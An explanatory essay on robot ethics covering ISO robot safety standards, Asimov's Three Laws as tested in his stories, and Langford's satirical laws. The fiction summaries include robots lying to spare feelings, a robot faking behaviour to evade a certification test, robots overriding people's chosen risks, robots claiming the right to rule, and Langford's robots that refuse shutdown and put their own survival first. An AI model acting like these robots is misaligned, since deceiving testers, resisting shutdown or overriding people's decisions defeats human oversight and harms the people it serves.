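# Rules for robots: roboethics, Asimov's and Langford's laws, and the attempt to write a standard

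## What a law or a standard for robots could mean

Roboethics is the study of what the people who design, make, sell and use robots owe to everyone else. People were proposing rules for robots before most robots existed. In 1942 the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave fictional robots three ranked laws (do not harm people, obey them, protect yourself), and engineers, professional societies, standards committees and legislatures have since written their own lists. Most of these lists have roughly the same goal of keeping people from getting hurt, but they differ greatly in who is meant to follow them and what happens when someone ignores them.

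Machine ethics, which is separate from roboethics, is the attempt to make a machine choose its own actions by ethical rules or reasoning. Suppose a care robot lifts patients out of bed and lowers them into wheelchairs. Roboethics covers whether a care home should buy the robot so that it can run the night shift with one fewer nurse. Machine ethics covers whether the robot should carry on when the nurse has ordered the lift and the patient says no. Whether people should build a robot that makes such decisions is again a question for roboethics. Some writers also use "roboethics" for the question of how people ought to treat robots.

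### What counts as a robot

For most purposes, a robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically with some autonomy. Rule-writers need a more precise definition, and they usually look to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), also known as ISO 8373, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning". Autonomy here means carrying out intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. A chatbot doesn't qualify because it moves nothing. ISO doesn't specify how much autonomy counts as "a degree", noting only that one can judge it by the quality of the machine's decisions and its independence from people. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), the draft of a new edition,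 keeps the definition word for word. National standards bodies were voting on that draft in mid-2026, so the 2021 text was still in use.

Suppose the maker of the lifting robot sells a cheaper version in which a nurse steers every movement of the arms with a joystick. ISO's vocabulary classes a remotely operated manipulator as a "robotic device", a mechanism that uses robotic technology but lacks some characteristic of a robot. The motors are the same and the patient could fall just as far, but a rule that covers "robots" as ISO defines them would not apply. Drafters can anticipate this gap. ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), also covers robotic devices used in personal care and treats them as personal care robots, so it would cover the joystick version.

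Whether a standard covers a robot depends as much on the robot's intended use as on its mechanism. ISO 13482 covers mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers, but it leaves out robots that are medical devices. The same lift could fall inside the standard as a home aid and outside it as hospital equipment. ISO's 2024 draft of the planned replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, sets no requirements for transporting people. Before spending money on tests, a maker would want to know whether moving a patient from a bed to a chair counts as transport.

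### Four kinds of rule

People use "robot law" to mean at least four different things. The table gives an invented example of each that could apply to the lifting robot.

| Kind of rule | Sample rule | Who has to follow it | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the machine | Stop the lift if the load shifts suddenly | The control software | The maker's engineers, by testing | A malfunction; someone repairs or withdraws the robot |
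| Professional or ethical duty | Do not approve a lift you believe to be unsafe | The engineer, or the nurse | Colleagues, a professional society, sometimes a licensing board | Reproach, expulsion, for some professions loss of a licence |
| Voluntary standard | The arms shall hold a stated overload for a stated time | A maker who claims to conform | The maker, a customer or an outside test body | No honest claim to conform; perhaps a lost certificate or sale |
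| Statute | Sell only machinery that is safe | Makers, importers, sellers, sometimes users | Regulators and courts | Fines, recalls, damages, in some cases prosecution |

Only the instruction acts on the robot itself, and the word "breach" doesn't quite fit it. If a sensor misreads the load and the arms let go, the robot has malfunctioned, not disobeyed, and nobody gains from punishing it. Any blame must fall on a person or a company, under one of the other three kinds of rule.

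Statutes, standards, programmed instructions and professional duties overlap in practice. A statute may require safe machinery, a standard may define "safe" as passing an overload test, and an engineer may pass that test by programming the machine to stop. A professional duty covers what the other three miss, such as an engineer's private doubt about a machine that passed every test, and it is the hardest of the four to check.

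### How ISO makes a standard

ISO's voting members are national bodies, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI), and these bodies nominate the experts who draft its standards. Committee TC 299 handles robots. It follows the procedure in ISO/IEC (2026), a rulebook that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology. The rulebook took effect on 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026).

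Someone, typically a national body, first proposes the work. The proposal needs a two-thirds majority of the committee's participating members who vote, and four or five participating members, depending on the committee's size, must promise to provide experts. A vote against counts only if it comes with a written justification. A working group then writes a draft, and the wider committee comments on it for at least eight weeks. The committee has to respond to every comment, and drafts circulate again until the chair judges that there is consensus. Consensus means that no important part of the interests concerned sustains its opposition on a substantial issue, though the decision need not be unanimous. If such opposition continues, the chair must try to resolve it but can go ahead if the attempt fails.

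The enquiry vote comes next and is open to all national bodies for twelve weeks. A draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The count excludes abstentions and votes against that come without technical comments. The second condition is often harder to meet. If the only voters are 24 participating members, 16 votes in favour satisfy the two-thirds rule, but the 8 against are a third of the total, so the draft fails. It would need 18 in favour. If the committee then makes technical changes, a final draft normally goes out for a six-week vote under the same thresholds. After that, no technical change is possible and ISO publishes the standard.

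This process is slow. The revision of ISO 13482 became a project in November 2021, its enquiry vote ran from August to November 2024, and the final draft was still in the approval phase in June 2026. Under the new rulebook, a project lapses if it hasn't reached the approval phase within 36 months, though it can get one extension of up to a year.

### "Shall", "should" and "may"

A reader who opens a standard expecting commandments will find a text in which small verbs carry most of the weight. Drafters have to follow the definitions of ISO/IEC (2021):

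- "Shall" marks a requirement, a criterion that someone can verify objectively and from which no deviation is permissible for a maker who claims to conform.
- "Should" marks a recommendation, a course that the committee thinks particularly suitable without ruling out others.
- "May" gives permission. For a mere possibility the drafter writes "can".

The rulebook reserves "must" for constraints that come from outside the document, such as a country's laws or the laws of nature. One of its examples is that fish must keep a balance of salt and water. For its own provisions, a committee might write that the lifting robot's arms shall hold one and a half times the rated load, that the robot should announce a lift before starting it, and that the maker may pad the arms with any washable material. A robot that didn't announce its lifts could still conform, but one whose arms couldn't hold the required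 load could not. Even "shall" binds only those who claim conformity.

The requirements in a standard must be verifiable. The rulebook bans phrases like "sufficiently strong" as subjective. It also bars any requirement on a product's reliability or lifetime if no known test can confirm it in a reasonably short time. Where possible, a requirement should specify performance rather than design. A standard for tables, for example, should set stability and strength tests rather than insist on four wooden legs. A command never to harm a person could not be a requirement, because no laboratory test can confirm that a robot will never do so.

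A committee can divide harm into specific hazards. The 2024 ISO draft for service robots covers batteries, the robot's shape, noise, mental stress, instability while carrying loads, collisions, and "autonomous decisions and actions". For most of these hazards, it has separate clauses on safe design, protective measures, information for the user, and verification.

Checking a product against such clauses is called conformity assessment. The maker can do it or pay an outside body to. ISO distinguishes verification, objective evidence that the product meets the requirements, from validation, evidence that it meets the requirements for a particular intended use. Hanging weights from the lifting robot's arms would be verification, while trials with people of different builds, some of them frightened or unable to help, would come closer to validation. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026) gives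 committees guidance on writing requirements and test methods with such assessment in mind.

A drawback of the method is that anything nobody knows how to test tends to stay vague or be left out. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) includes a complaint of this sort from Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, who argues that the update of ISO 13482 lacks limits, test methods and enforcement mechanisms fit for the complexities of people and robots working together. It is fair to ask a committee for limits and test methods, but the committee has little room to act on enforcement because the drafting rules forbid it to put legal requirements in a standard.

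### How a voluntary standard gains force

A standard by itself obliges nobody, according to ISO and IEC, but a law or a contract can make it binding. If a hospital group's purchase terms require every lifting robot to conform to a named standard, a supplier who delivers one that doesn't is in breach of contract. The roboticist Alan Winfield writes in *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI* that governments can influence a whole supply chain this way without passing any regulation, by making conformity a condition of public procurement. Similarly, if an authority will license only systems that meet a safety standard, the standard is compulsory in practice. Winfield also expects ethically aware customers and professional codes to have some influence, but this seems less reliable, since neither stops a determined maker from selling.

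A standard affects negligence claims less directly. Suppose the lifting robot drops a patient and she sues. The court has to decide whether the maker took reasonable care, and a published standard is useful evidence of what a careful maker would have done. Ignoring the standard hurts the maker's case. Following it helps, but may not be enough if the maker knew of a danger that the standard missed. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, warn that judges and contractual partners could decide that a company should have known and followed even the non-binding parts of a standard. They present this as a risk, not as a count of past cases. They advise committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary and to consider leaving it out if it is not.

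The European Union has the most formal route. Its legislators write broad essential safety requirements and leave the engineering detail to the European standards bodies. Once the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and authorities presume, unless shown otherwise, that a product built to it meets the legal requirements it covers. The maker of the lifting robot could still do things differently, but would then have to show by other means that the robot satisfies the law. Following the standard is cheaper for most companies, so it has a good deal of practical force even though it is voluntary. The 2024 draft for service robots has two annexes that match it to EU law, one for the machinery directive of 2006 and the other for the machinery regulation of 2023.

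### Implicit and explicit ethical standards

Winfield argues that every standard rests on some principle, often an ethical one. For example, ISO 13482 rests on the principle that products should do no harm, and the Wi-Fi standard rests on the benefits of equipment that works together. Winfield calls all of these implicit ethical standards. An explicit ethical standard addresses clearly stated ethical concerns and aims to remove, or at least reduce or reveal, the potential for unethical effects. Winfield says the first in robotics was almost certainly BS 8611, a 2016 British guide to assessing a robot's ethical risks.

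An implicit standard for the lifting robot would limit how hard its arms may press. An explicit one would address whether a camera records the patient undressed, or whether she loses her only conversation of the morning when the nurse no longer comes. Safety committees have mostly not addressed such questions, and BSI told consumers in a brochure that ISO 13482 does not cover ethical issues.

The distinction is about a standard's stated purpose and tells us little about its effects. A clause on braking distance may well prevent more suffering than a page on dignity. Ethical standards can also be harder to test. No instrument measures loss of trust, so it is hard to write a "shall" clause about it, and BS 8611 is guidance on how to assess and reduce risks. Winfield argues that some ethical principles can be made measurable, and gives the example of P7001, a project Winfield chairs at the IEEE,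 a professional body for engineers that also issues standards. P7001 starts from the principle that people should always be able to find out the reason for any decision an autonomous system makes. The group set out to define testable levels of transparency for five sets of people: users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers or expert witnesses, and the wider public. The patient in the lifting robot's arms might need to ask it why it stopped and get a plain answer, while an investigator would need the log of what the sensors recorded before she fell.

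## Asimov's Three Laws and how his stories broke them, 1942 to 1985

Isaac Asimov devised the best-known laws for robots because he was tired of stories in which artificial beings turn on humans. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist's creature destroys his family. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), artificial workers wipe out humankind. Čapek called them robots, from a Czech word that Bear, in *All the Robots and Isaac Asimov*, translates roughly as "unwilling worker". Science-fiction magazines then repeated the story until, as Asimov recalled in *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), there seemed to be only one thing a robot could do. He also disliked the moral that some knowledge is best left alone. People already make dangerous things safer by putting hilts on knives, banisters on stairs and safety valves on pressure cookers, and he expected engineers to treat robots the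 same way.

Asimov's first robot story, about a mechanical nursemaid called Robbie, appeared in 1940 without any stated laws. That December he pitched a story about a telepathic robot to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science-Fiction*, and according to Kirkus Reviews, Campbell set out the rules such a robot would have to follow. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* records that Asimov attributed the laws to Campbell, while Campbell thought they were already implicit in Asimov's stories. The First Law appeared alone in "Liar!" in May 1941, and all three appeared in "Runaround" in March 1942.

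Black Gate's *The First Three Laws of Robotics* traces a set of three laws published before Asimov's to a June 1941 story by William P. McGivern, in which a robot must be industrious, efficient and useful. None of these laws would stop the robot from hurting someone.

### The laws and their ranking

Asimov's laws are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being. Nor may it let a human being come to harm by doing nothing (the "inaction" clause).
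2. A robot must obey the orders given it by human beings, unless an order would conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so would conflict with the First Law or the Second.

Read literally, the laws are strictly ranked. A robot must walk into a furnace if someone orders it to, even for a silly reason, but it must refuse to push a person in, however urgent the order. If it sees a child about to fall into a river, it must drop its errand and help, because the First Law also forbids letting a human come to harm through inaction. Asimov took that clause from a satirical poem by Arthur Hugh Clough, in which the commandment against killing comes with the assurance that nobody need try too hard to keep others alive.

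The laws don't define "human being" or "harm". They also don't specify what a robot should do when every option hurts someone, or how sure it has to be before acting. This suited Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that the 61 words of the laws had just enough ambiguity to supply the conflicts he needed for new stories.

A writer who needs a plot will pick cases where the laws go wrong, so Asimov's stories don't show how often the laws would fail. Roger Clarke later asked whether the fiction vindicates the laws at all. Still, one story is enough to show that a law's wording permits a particular failure.

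### "Runaround" and the balance point

In *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942), two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, go to Mercury to reopen a mine on its sunlit side. They need selenium to repair the failing photocell banks that shield them from the sun, so Donovan sends their one modern robot, Speedy, to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later it hasn't come back. Donovan has tracked its radio signal and found it circling the pool. When the men get close enough to call to it, it staggers about quoting Gilbert and Sullivan.

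Powell works out what has happened from how the laws operate in a robot's brain. Each law sets up a "potential" that drives the robot towards an action or away from it, and the robot follows the stronger one. An order normally sets up a higher potential than self-preservation does, which puts the Second Law above the Third. But Speedy cost as much as a battleship, so its makers strengthened the Third Law. Donovan also gave the order casually, as a routine errand, so the Second Law's potential is weak.

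Volcanic gas near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which corrodes the iron in Speedy's body, and the danger rises as the robot gets closer. At a certain distance, the strong push away from the pool equals the weak pull towards it. Speedy retreats if it gets closer than this and advances if it moves farther away, so it keeps circling the pool at that distance.

Asimov gives no figures for the potentials, so the numbers here are invented. The danger is 10 units at the pool and falls by 2 units per mile, to zero five miles out. An ordinary robot's push away from danger equals the danger, and Speedy's is twice that. A casual order pulls with a strength of 12 at any distance, and an urgent one with a strength of 30.

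| Robot | Order | Pull towards pool | Push away, at the pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Casual | 12 | 10 | Reaches the pool |
| Ordinary | Urgent | 30 | 10 | Reaches the pool |
| Speedy | Casual | 12 | 20 | Circles at two miles |
| Speedy | Urgent | 30 | 20 | Reaches the pool |

For Speedy, the push at a distance of *d* miles is 2 × (10 − 2*d*), or 20 − 4*d*. It equals the casual order's pull of 12 when *d* is 2. With these numbers, neither the strengthened law nor the casual order alone would have stopped the robot.

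The engineers first try increasing the danger. They throw jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide in the heat, and Speedy backs away from the gas. In the invented numbers, two extra units of danger would move the balance point from two miles to three. When the gas drifts off, the robot goes back to its circle.

Powell walks out into the sunlight, too far to get back alone, and calls to Speedy that he is dying. The First Law overrides the other two, and Speedy carries him to the shade. Donovan then sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and the robot returns in 42 minutes.

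As worded, the Third Law gives Speedy no excuse for staying away from the first pool. The written laws are strictly ranked, but in the robot's brain they compete by strength, and the result matches the ranking only if no law has been made too strong. Speedy's makers had made the Third Law too strong because the robot was expensive. Powell could find the fault because he knew how the brain worked and remembered the advance notices for Speedy's model. If he had known only the text of the laws, he would have expected to find the robot at the pool.

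### Every answer hurts someone

In "Liar!", which Asimov collected in *I, Robot* (1950), an unknown fault in assembly leaves a robot named Herbie able to read minds. Susan Calvin, the psychologist at the company that makes the robots, is secretly in love with a colleague, and Herbie falsely tells her that the colleague loves her too. It also falsely tells a mathematician, Peter Bogert, that the director has resigned and that Bogert will succeed him. Herbie can see which answers would hurt, and it counts hurt feelings as harm, so it gives people the answers they want.

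Calvin then finds out that her colleague is about to marry someone else, and she uses the First Law to take revenge on Herbie. Bogert and the director want to know what went wrong in Herbie's assembly. Herbie knows, but learning the answer from a machine would wound their pride, and being refused it would hurt them too. Calvin repeats the dilemma aloud until Herbie's mind breaks down permanently.

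Once "harm" included hurt feelings, the First Law led Herbie to lie, because it had no rule for weighing a small hurt today against a larger one next week. Its inaction clause also kept him from staying silent. In *The Robots of Dawn* (1983), Asimov's more advanced robots judge which harm is greater and can choose at random if the harms are equal. This saves the robot from the dilemma, but someone still has to decide how to compare different harms, such as humiliation and a broken arm.

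### Taking out the inaction clause

In "Little Lost Robot", from 1947, a government has the company build a few robots without the inaction clause, so their First Law only forbids harming people. The robots are for a research station where physicists sometimes have to step into gamma radiation that would take more than half an hour to hurt them. The station's ordinary robots rush in to drag them out, and in stronger fields the radiation destroys the robots on the way. Explaining that a short exposure is safe doesn't help, because the robots answer that a person might forget the time and stay for an hour. Ordering them to keep out doesn't help either, since orders rank below the First Law.

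When Calvin finds out, she describes how such a robot could kill a man without breaking the shorter law. It could drop a heavy weight above him, knowing that it is quick enough to catch the weight in time, so letting go would not itself harm him. Once the weight was falling, the robot could change its mind and not catch it.

After an exasperated physicist tells Nestor 10, one of the modified robots, to go lose itself, it hides among 62 normal robots of the same model. The company had left serial numbers off the whole model to keep the modification secret, so Calvin has to identify the robot by its behaviour. She has a weight dropped towards a man, with a force beam ready to knock it aside. The normal robots can't help dashing forward, and Nestor 10 copies them. When she repeats the test with electric cables in the way that the robots believe would destroy them, all 63 stay seated. Nestor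 10 has persuaded the others that a robot destroyed before it reaches the man can't save anyone.

She finally catches it by telling the robots that gamma rays will block their path, then using harmless infrared instead. Only Nestor 10 has learned enough physics at the station to tell the two apart, and it starts forward before remembering that the others can't.

Nestor 10 knew what Calvin was looking for and had a reason to fake its responses. A robot that can do this is a problem for anyone who wants to certify that a machine follows a rule. Hanging weights from a lifting robot's arms is a good test partly because the robot can't recognise that it is being tested.

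### Too much protection

The physicists' complaint was fair, though, because the full First Law made robots interfere whenever people faced a risk, even one they had chosen to take. Jack Williamson imagined a whole society with that problem in "With Folded Hands" (1947), later expanded into the novel *The Humanoids*. His robots follow a directive to serve, obey and guard people from harm. They protect people from dangerous activities, unhealthy habits, stress and unhappiness, until people have nothing left to do but sit with folded hands.

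Asimov's Three Laws would make robots as hard to stop as Williamson's, which don't follow them. The First Law outranks obedience, so a robot must ignore an order to leave someone at risk. A lifting robot in a care home could refuse to let a recovering patient try to stand, and neither she nor the nurse could overrule it. The Conversation's *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be* similarly objects that the laws might suit a robot whose main goal is to keep an elderly person safe, but that people also need the freedom to harm themselves.

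Without the inaction clause, the First Law lets a robot stand by while a falling weight hits someone, but restoring the clause makes robots overprotective again. A better version would have to specify which risks a person may accept, and on whose behalf, so it would be much longer than the 61 words of the Three Laws.

### What the robot doesn't know

In *Runaround*, nobody tells the robot Speedy that the engineers will die without the selenium. If someone had, the First Law might have made it go straight to the pool. A robot can also be dangerous because it lacks information, and a murderer can deliberately keep it ignorant.

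In Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1957), the detective Elijah Baley points out that people misquote the First Law. A robot can avoid only the harm it knows about, so the law should say that a robot may not knowingly harm a person or knowingly let one come to harm. A criminal could therefore use robots to kill by dividing the task between them. One robot could pour a clear poison into a jug without knowing what it was, and another, which didn't see this, could serve it to a dinner guest. The guest would die even though both robots had obeyed the law. Baley also imagines a warship with a robot brain, no crew and no life support, which might assume that every other ship was empty too and open fire.

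Better wording probably couldn't fix this, because robots that refused every task whose purpose they couldn't trace would be useless in a kitchen. Baley's version does at least lead investigators to the right suspect, the person who arranged the errands.

### Who counts as human

The laws also depend on how someone defines "human". In *Robots and Empire* (1985), the robots in charge on the planet Solaria recognise people as human only if they speak with a Solarian accent, so they can attack visitors without breaking any of the Three Laws. The Solarians wanted robots that would protect only Solarians, and they got them by changing this definition and leaving the laws as they were.

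Robots can also change the definition of "human" themselves. In "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), two advanced robots reason that being human does not depend on flesh and that they, as the best thinkers on the planet, are the only true humans. They then wait for the day when they will rule. Asimov had written the Three Laws to avoid plots about robot revolt, but in this story the laws lead to one.

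Other writers parodied the laws. John Sladek's *Tik-Tok* (1983) has a cheerful murderer whose "asimov circuits" have failed, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. David Langford's version of the laws protects only authorised personnel.

### The Zeroth Law

Asimov also widened the First Law from each human being to humanity as a whole. The idea first appears in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), set in 2052. As Deseret News (2026) recounts, supercomputers called Machines have ended famine and unemployment but now seem to be making mistakes. Calvin concludes that the mistakes are deliberate. The Machines are slightly harming a few of their opponents because they judge that humanity would be worse off without the Machines.

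*Robots and Empire* turns this into a law that outranks the original three, which is why Asimov numbered it zero. A robot may not harm humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm, so it may injure a person for the sake of humanity. The first robot to act on this law, the telepathic Giskard, lets a plot to make the Earth slowly radioactive go ahead because it believes people will do better if they have to settle other worlds. Giskard can't be certain of this, and the doubt destroys its brain.

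Giskard's companion Daneel carries the law on for thousands of years and, in *Foundation and Earth* (1986), admits that it never worked in practice. Daneel explains that a human being is a concrete object, so one can estimate an injury to a person, but "humanity is an abstraction". Giskard's choice shows the difficulty. To judge it, a robot would have to weigh illness and exile on Earth against the lives of people not yet born, on planets not yet settled, and compare both with a history that never happened, which it could not do with any measurement available at the time.

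As a remedy, Daneel tries to merge humanity into a single collective organism. This is drastic, but it would make the Zeroth Law testable, because a robot could at least observe the organism. Without such a merger, the law lets a robot hurt anyone based on a forecast that the victim cannot show to be wrong.

### Are these the laws of any good tool?

In *The Three Laws* (1981), an essay for the computing magazine *Compute!*, Asimov called his laws obvious and argued that they apply to every tool. His example was a knife. It needs a handle so that users don't cut their fingers off. It needs a sharp edge to cut well, provided that this is safe. It also needs tough material that won't snap or go blunt, provided that the toughness doesn't interfere with safety or effectiveness. He had made the same point in a 1980 essay, quoted by Inside Science, where he said that a robot should meet safety standards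 like any other machine.

This holds up well as advice to designers. A manufacturer should think first about injury, then whether the product works, then how long it lasts. But the laws for a knife are much weaker than those for a robot. The first law of "knifedom" protects the person holding the knife, so a murderer can use a knife that satisfies all three of its laws, whereas a robot would have to refuse. Nobody expects a knife to rescue people, either. The nearest thing to an inaction clause in ordinary equipment is a device like the safety valve, which opens at a set pressure and needs no concept of harm.

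Real tools don't follow a strict ranking either. A sharp kitchen knife will cut some of its users, and if safety always came first, nobody could sell one. Designers decide how much danger to accept, and they accept a little in return for a lot of usefulness. In this respect Speedy's brain, in which the strength of each law can be adjusted, is more like a real product than the written laws are.

The biggest difference is that the maker of a knife can settle every question about the handle before the knife leaves the workshop, whereas a robot under the Three Laws has to recognise a human being, foresee an injury and understand an order itself, each time and in places its makers never saw. Michael Anissimov, who worked at a think tank devoted to safe AI, wrote in 2004, as Inside Science reports, that it is "not so straightforward" to turn a set of statements into a mind that follows them. A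 contributor to Creative Computing (1977) had already run into this problem. The writer's plan for an intelligent robot covered a strong spherical case for the brain, power leads, coolant pipes and a means of getting about, but the writer could not see how to include the Three Laws.

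## Langford's satirical laws, 1985

In November 1985 the British writer David Langford told a science-fiction convention that robots would eventually get three laws, but not Asimov's. Under Langford's satirical laws, robots spare government staff, kill intruders and, because they are expensive, defend themselves. Langford had previously worked for the kind of employer that might buy such a robot.

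Langford studied physics at Oxford and, according to his website, was a weapons physicist from 1975 to 1980 at the Atomic Weapons Research Establishment in Aldermaston, the centre of Britain's nuclear warhead work. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on him gives the same job and dates. He co-edits that encyclopedia, so it isn't an independent source, but the job fits what he went on to write. His first solo book, *War in 2080* (1979), was about future military technology and drew heavily on science fiction. His novel *The Leaky Establishment* (1984) is a comedy about misplaced nuclear warheads that many readers have assumed is set at Aldermaston.

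### An aside in a speech

The convention was Novacon 15, which drew 340 people to a hotel in Coventry, according to Fancyclopedia 3's *Novacon 15*. Langford and the novelist James White were the guests of honour. Langford's speech, *A Load of Crystal Balls*, makes fun of attempts to predict the future, including *The Third Millennium*, a history of the years 2000 to 3000 that he had just published with Brian Stableford. The two had told everyone involved that the book was speculation, not prediction, but according to the American edition's jacket, they believed they could predict the next thousand years.

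Langford's laws are a joke made in a single parenthesis. He has been discussing the novelist John Sladek's theory that people will build robots in human shape, however inefficient, because the idea is fun. *The Third Millennium* therefore includes a humanoid robot that reads Dostoevsky and becomes suicidal. Langford regrets that he couldn't also sneak in his own version of the Three Laws, which he gives in the form he predicts "they will eventually emerge".

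Earlier in the speech, Langford mocks Asimov for calling George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* very bad science fiction because the real 1980s had turned out differently. Langford replies that Orwell was writing about 1948. Langford's own laws make most sense in the same way, as a description in the future tense of how states already guarded secret and expensive things.

The fanzine *Prevert* printed the speech in 1986, and *Platen Stories*, a collection of Langford's fan writing, reprinted it a year later. In *It's The Law*, a column for the magazine *SFX* published in or before 2010, Langford remembers only that he invented the laws at "some SF convention", and adds that real robots are more likely to follow them than to follow Asimov's.

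### Clause by clause

In Langford's version:

1. A robot will not harm authorised government personnel, but it "will terminate intruders with extreme prejudice", a Vietnam-era euphemism for killing them.
2. Authorised personnel can give a robot orders, but the Third Law overrides them.
3. If anything threatens the robot, it will defend itself "with lethal antipersonnel weaponry, because a robot is bloody expensive".

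| | Asimov | Langford |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the robot must not harm | Any human being | Authorised government personnel |
| Whom it must rescue | Anyone it could save from harm | Nobody |
| Whom it must kill | Nobody | Intruders |
| Whose orders count | Any human being's | Authorised personnel's |
| When it must refuse an order | When obeying would let someone come to harm | When obeying would endanger the robot |
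| When it must risk itself | To protect people or to obey | Never |
| Reason given | None | The price of a robot |

Asimov's laws protect everyone, whereas Langford's protect only authorised people and make a target of anyone else who enters the premises, even by accident. Langford's laws don't forbid a robot from allowing harm through inaction, so it could let an authorised general drown without breaking any of them. They also don't cover people who are neither authorised nor intruders, such as a pedestrian walking past the fence.

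Langford reverses Asimov's order by ranking self-preservation above obedience. An owner can send one of Asimov's robots into a minefield, but one of Langford's would refuse, and it would also refuse an order to shut down for good. Langford's robots put their own survival first because they are expensive. Speedy's makers in "Runaround" also worried about cost, but they still ranked obedience higher, at least formally.

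Asimov specified in each of his lower laws which laws override it, so on paper there is always an answer when two of them conflict. Langford's Second Law gives way to the Third, but neither the First nor the Third gives way to any other law, so the text doesn't settle a conflict between those two. If a technician with a valid pass arrives to dismantle the robot, it should defend itself with lethal weapons under the Third Law but must not harm her under the First.

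There is a smaller gap between the first two laws. The First protects only authorised government personnel, while the Second makes robots obey all authorised personnel. A private contractor with a pass could therefore command a robot that was free to shoot her. Langford was joking and probably didn't intend this, but people who draft real rules spend much of their time looking for such slips.

### A lost child at the fence

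Suppose a six-year-old wanders through a gap in a government laboratory's fence at night. The robot guarding the site has orders to keep everyone out.

Under Asimov's laws the robot can't hurt the child. If sending her away would leave her in the cold or beside a busy road, the First Law overrides its orders and it has to help, probably by leaving its post and carrying her to an adult. A burglar who understood the First Law could exploit this by sending a child in first and walking through the unguarded gap. The robot might also struggle to decide whether picking up a terrified child would upset her more than leaving her to cry, the sort of question that destroyed the mind-reading robot in "Liar!".

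Langford's robot kills the child as an intruder because she has no pass, without needing to work out that she is a child.

Suppose an officer sees her on a camera in time and orders the robot to hold its fire. The First Law requires the robot to kill intruders, and the Second requires it to obey orders. The Second Law's only exception is for orders that conflict with the Third, so the robot should arguably obey the officer. But if the frightened child then throws a stone at the robot, holding fire puts it at risk, so the Third Law overrides the order and the robot shoots her. The Third Law sets no minimum threat, so even the risk of a cracked lens would be enough.

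If the robot identified people by their passes, she would be safe wearing her mother's, and so would a spy wearing a stolen one.

### Testing the two sets of laws

Langford's laws have no connection with ISO or any other standards body. Langford didn't mention standards in the speech or lay the laws out as one. The wording isn't in ISO style either, because ISO's drafters mark a requirement with "shall" and Langford wrote "will". Still, imagining a laboratory that had to test a robot against each set of laws shows a difference between the sets.

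To test Langford's First Law, the laboratory could send people towards a robot with its weapon disabled. Some would carry valid passes, some expired ones and some none, and the testers would count how often the robot aimed at the wrong person. For the Second Law, people with and without passes would give it identical orders. For the Third, the testers could attack it with hammers and add up the cost of repairs. These tests are possible because an office issues and records the passes, so the testers know the correct response in advance.

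Testers would have no list to check Asimov's First Law against, because nobody keeps a record of harm. The inaction clause is even harder to test, because they would also need to know every injury the robot could have prevented.

Langford's laws are easier to test than Asimov's, but this doesn't make them safe. At a hypothetical site where 500 staff each pass the robot four times a day, it would make 2,000 checks a day. If its pass reader wrongly rejected one valid pass in 10,000, the robot would mistake a member of staff for an intruder and shoot them about once every five days. Yet the same reader would have about a 90 per cent chance of making no mistakes in a test of 1,000 valid passes before installation.

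A test of how well the robot checks passes also doesn't assess whether a missing pass is a good enough reason to kill someone, so the robot could get every check right and still shoot the child at the fence.

### Authority as an exception

Other writers have kept the First Law but added permission to break it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the laws of robotics, which carries Langford's initials but leaves out his own laws, calls one such rule "highly plausible". The rule comes from Terry Pratchett's comic fantasy *Going Postal* (2004), in which a swindler tells a golem, a clay servant, that it may not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm. The golem adds that it may if "Duly Constituted Authority" orders it to. Pratchett had made a similar joke in *The Dark Side of the Sun* (1976), where a robot excuses itself by citing the Eleventh Law of Robotics, Clause C, as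 amended.

Pratchett's golem is less dangerous to a stranger than Langford's guard robot. The golem leaves strangers alone until someone in authority orders otherwise, so a person has to decide on each killing, and others could question that person later. Langford's robot needs no order because its makers decided in advance how it would treat all intruders.

In January 2013, a petition on the White House website asked for something close to the golem's rule, apparently in earnest. It called for laws to keep an AI from harming human beings, except in military use permitted by "Authorized people," whom the petitioner didn't specify.

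### Robots that misread the law

Most earlier parodies of the Three Laws were about wording. John Sladek's "Broot Force" appeared in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* in September 1972 under the name I-Click As-I-Move. Its robots obey the Three Laws of Robish, which match Asimov's word for word, but they keep finding loopholes, usually with bloody results. Jocelyn Paine retold one of its jokes loosely, from memory, in *When the Careless Killer Robots Come* (2010). In Paine's version, a robot on a test run to a department store kills 187 customers and eleven policemen. When its maker reminds it of the First Law, the robot realizes it had misread "injure" as "inure".

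Langford had tried this kind of joke himself. *Sex Pirates of the Blood Asteroid*, a parody of space adventure stories that Author Wars dates to 1979, has a "Vomisa" robot (Asimov backwards). Unlike Sladek's robot, it was given the right word, "injure", but its makers never taught it what the word means. In both cases the makers wanted a safe robot and failed to get one, as happens in many of Asimov's own stories.

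Under Langford's 1985 laws, a robot that kills an intruder has understood its instructions and done what its owner wanted. Better wording or a more intelligent robot would put the intruder in more danger.

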